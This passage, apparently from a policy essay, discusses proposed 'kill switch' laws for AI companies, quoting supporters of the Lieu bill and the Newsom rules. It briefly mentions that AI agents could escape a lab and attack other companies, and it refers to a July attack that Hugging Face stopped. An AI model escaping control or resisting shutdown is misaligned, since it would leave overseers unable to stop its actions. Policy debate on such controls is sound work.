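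Supporters of these powers think the risks are worth taking. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes a statement from Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who praised Lieu's bill as a step toward making sure that people have "a foot ready at the brake". In Rubio-Licht (2026), *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that lawsuits come too late when agents can escape a lab and attack other companies. Opponents can answer that a shutdown order would also have come too late in July, because Hugging Face had already stopped the attack when OpenAI learned of it. That is a good reason to require better monitoring as well, but it doesn't address cases where a model is still running or a launch is a week away.
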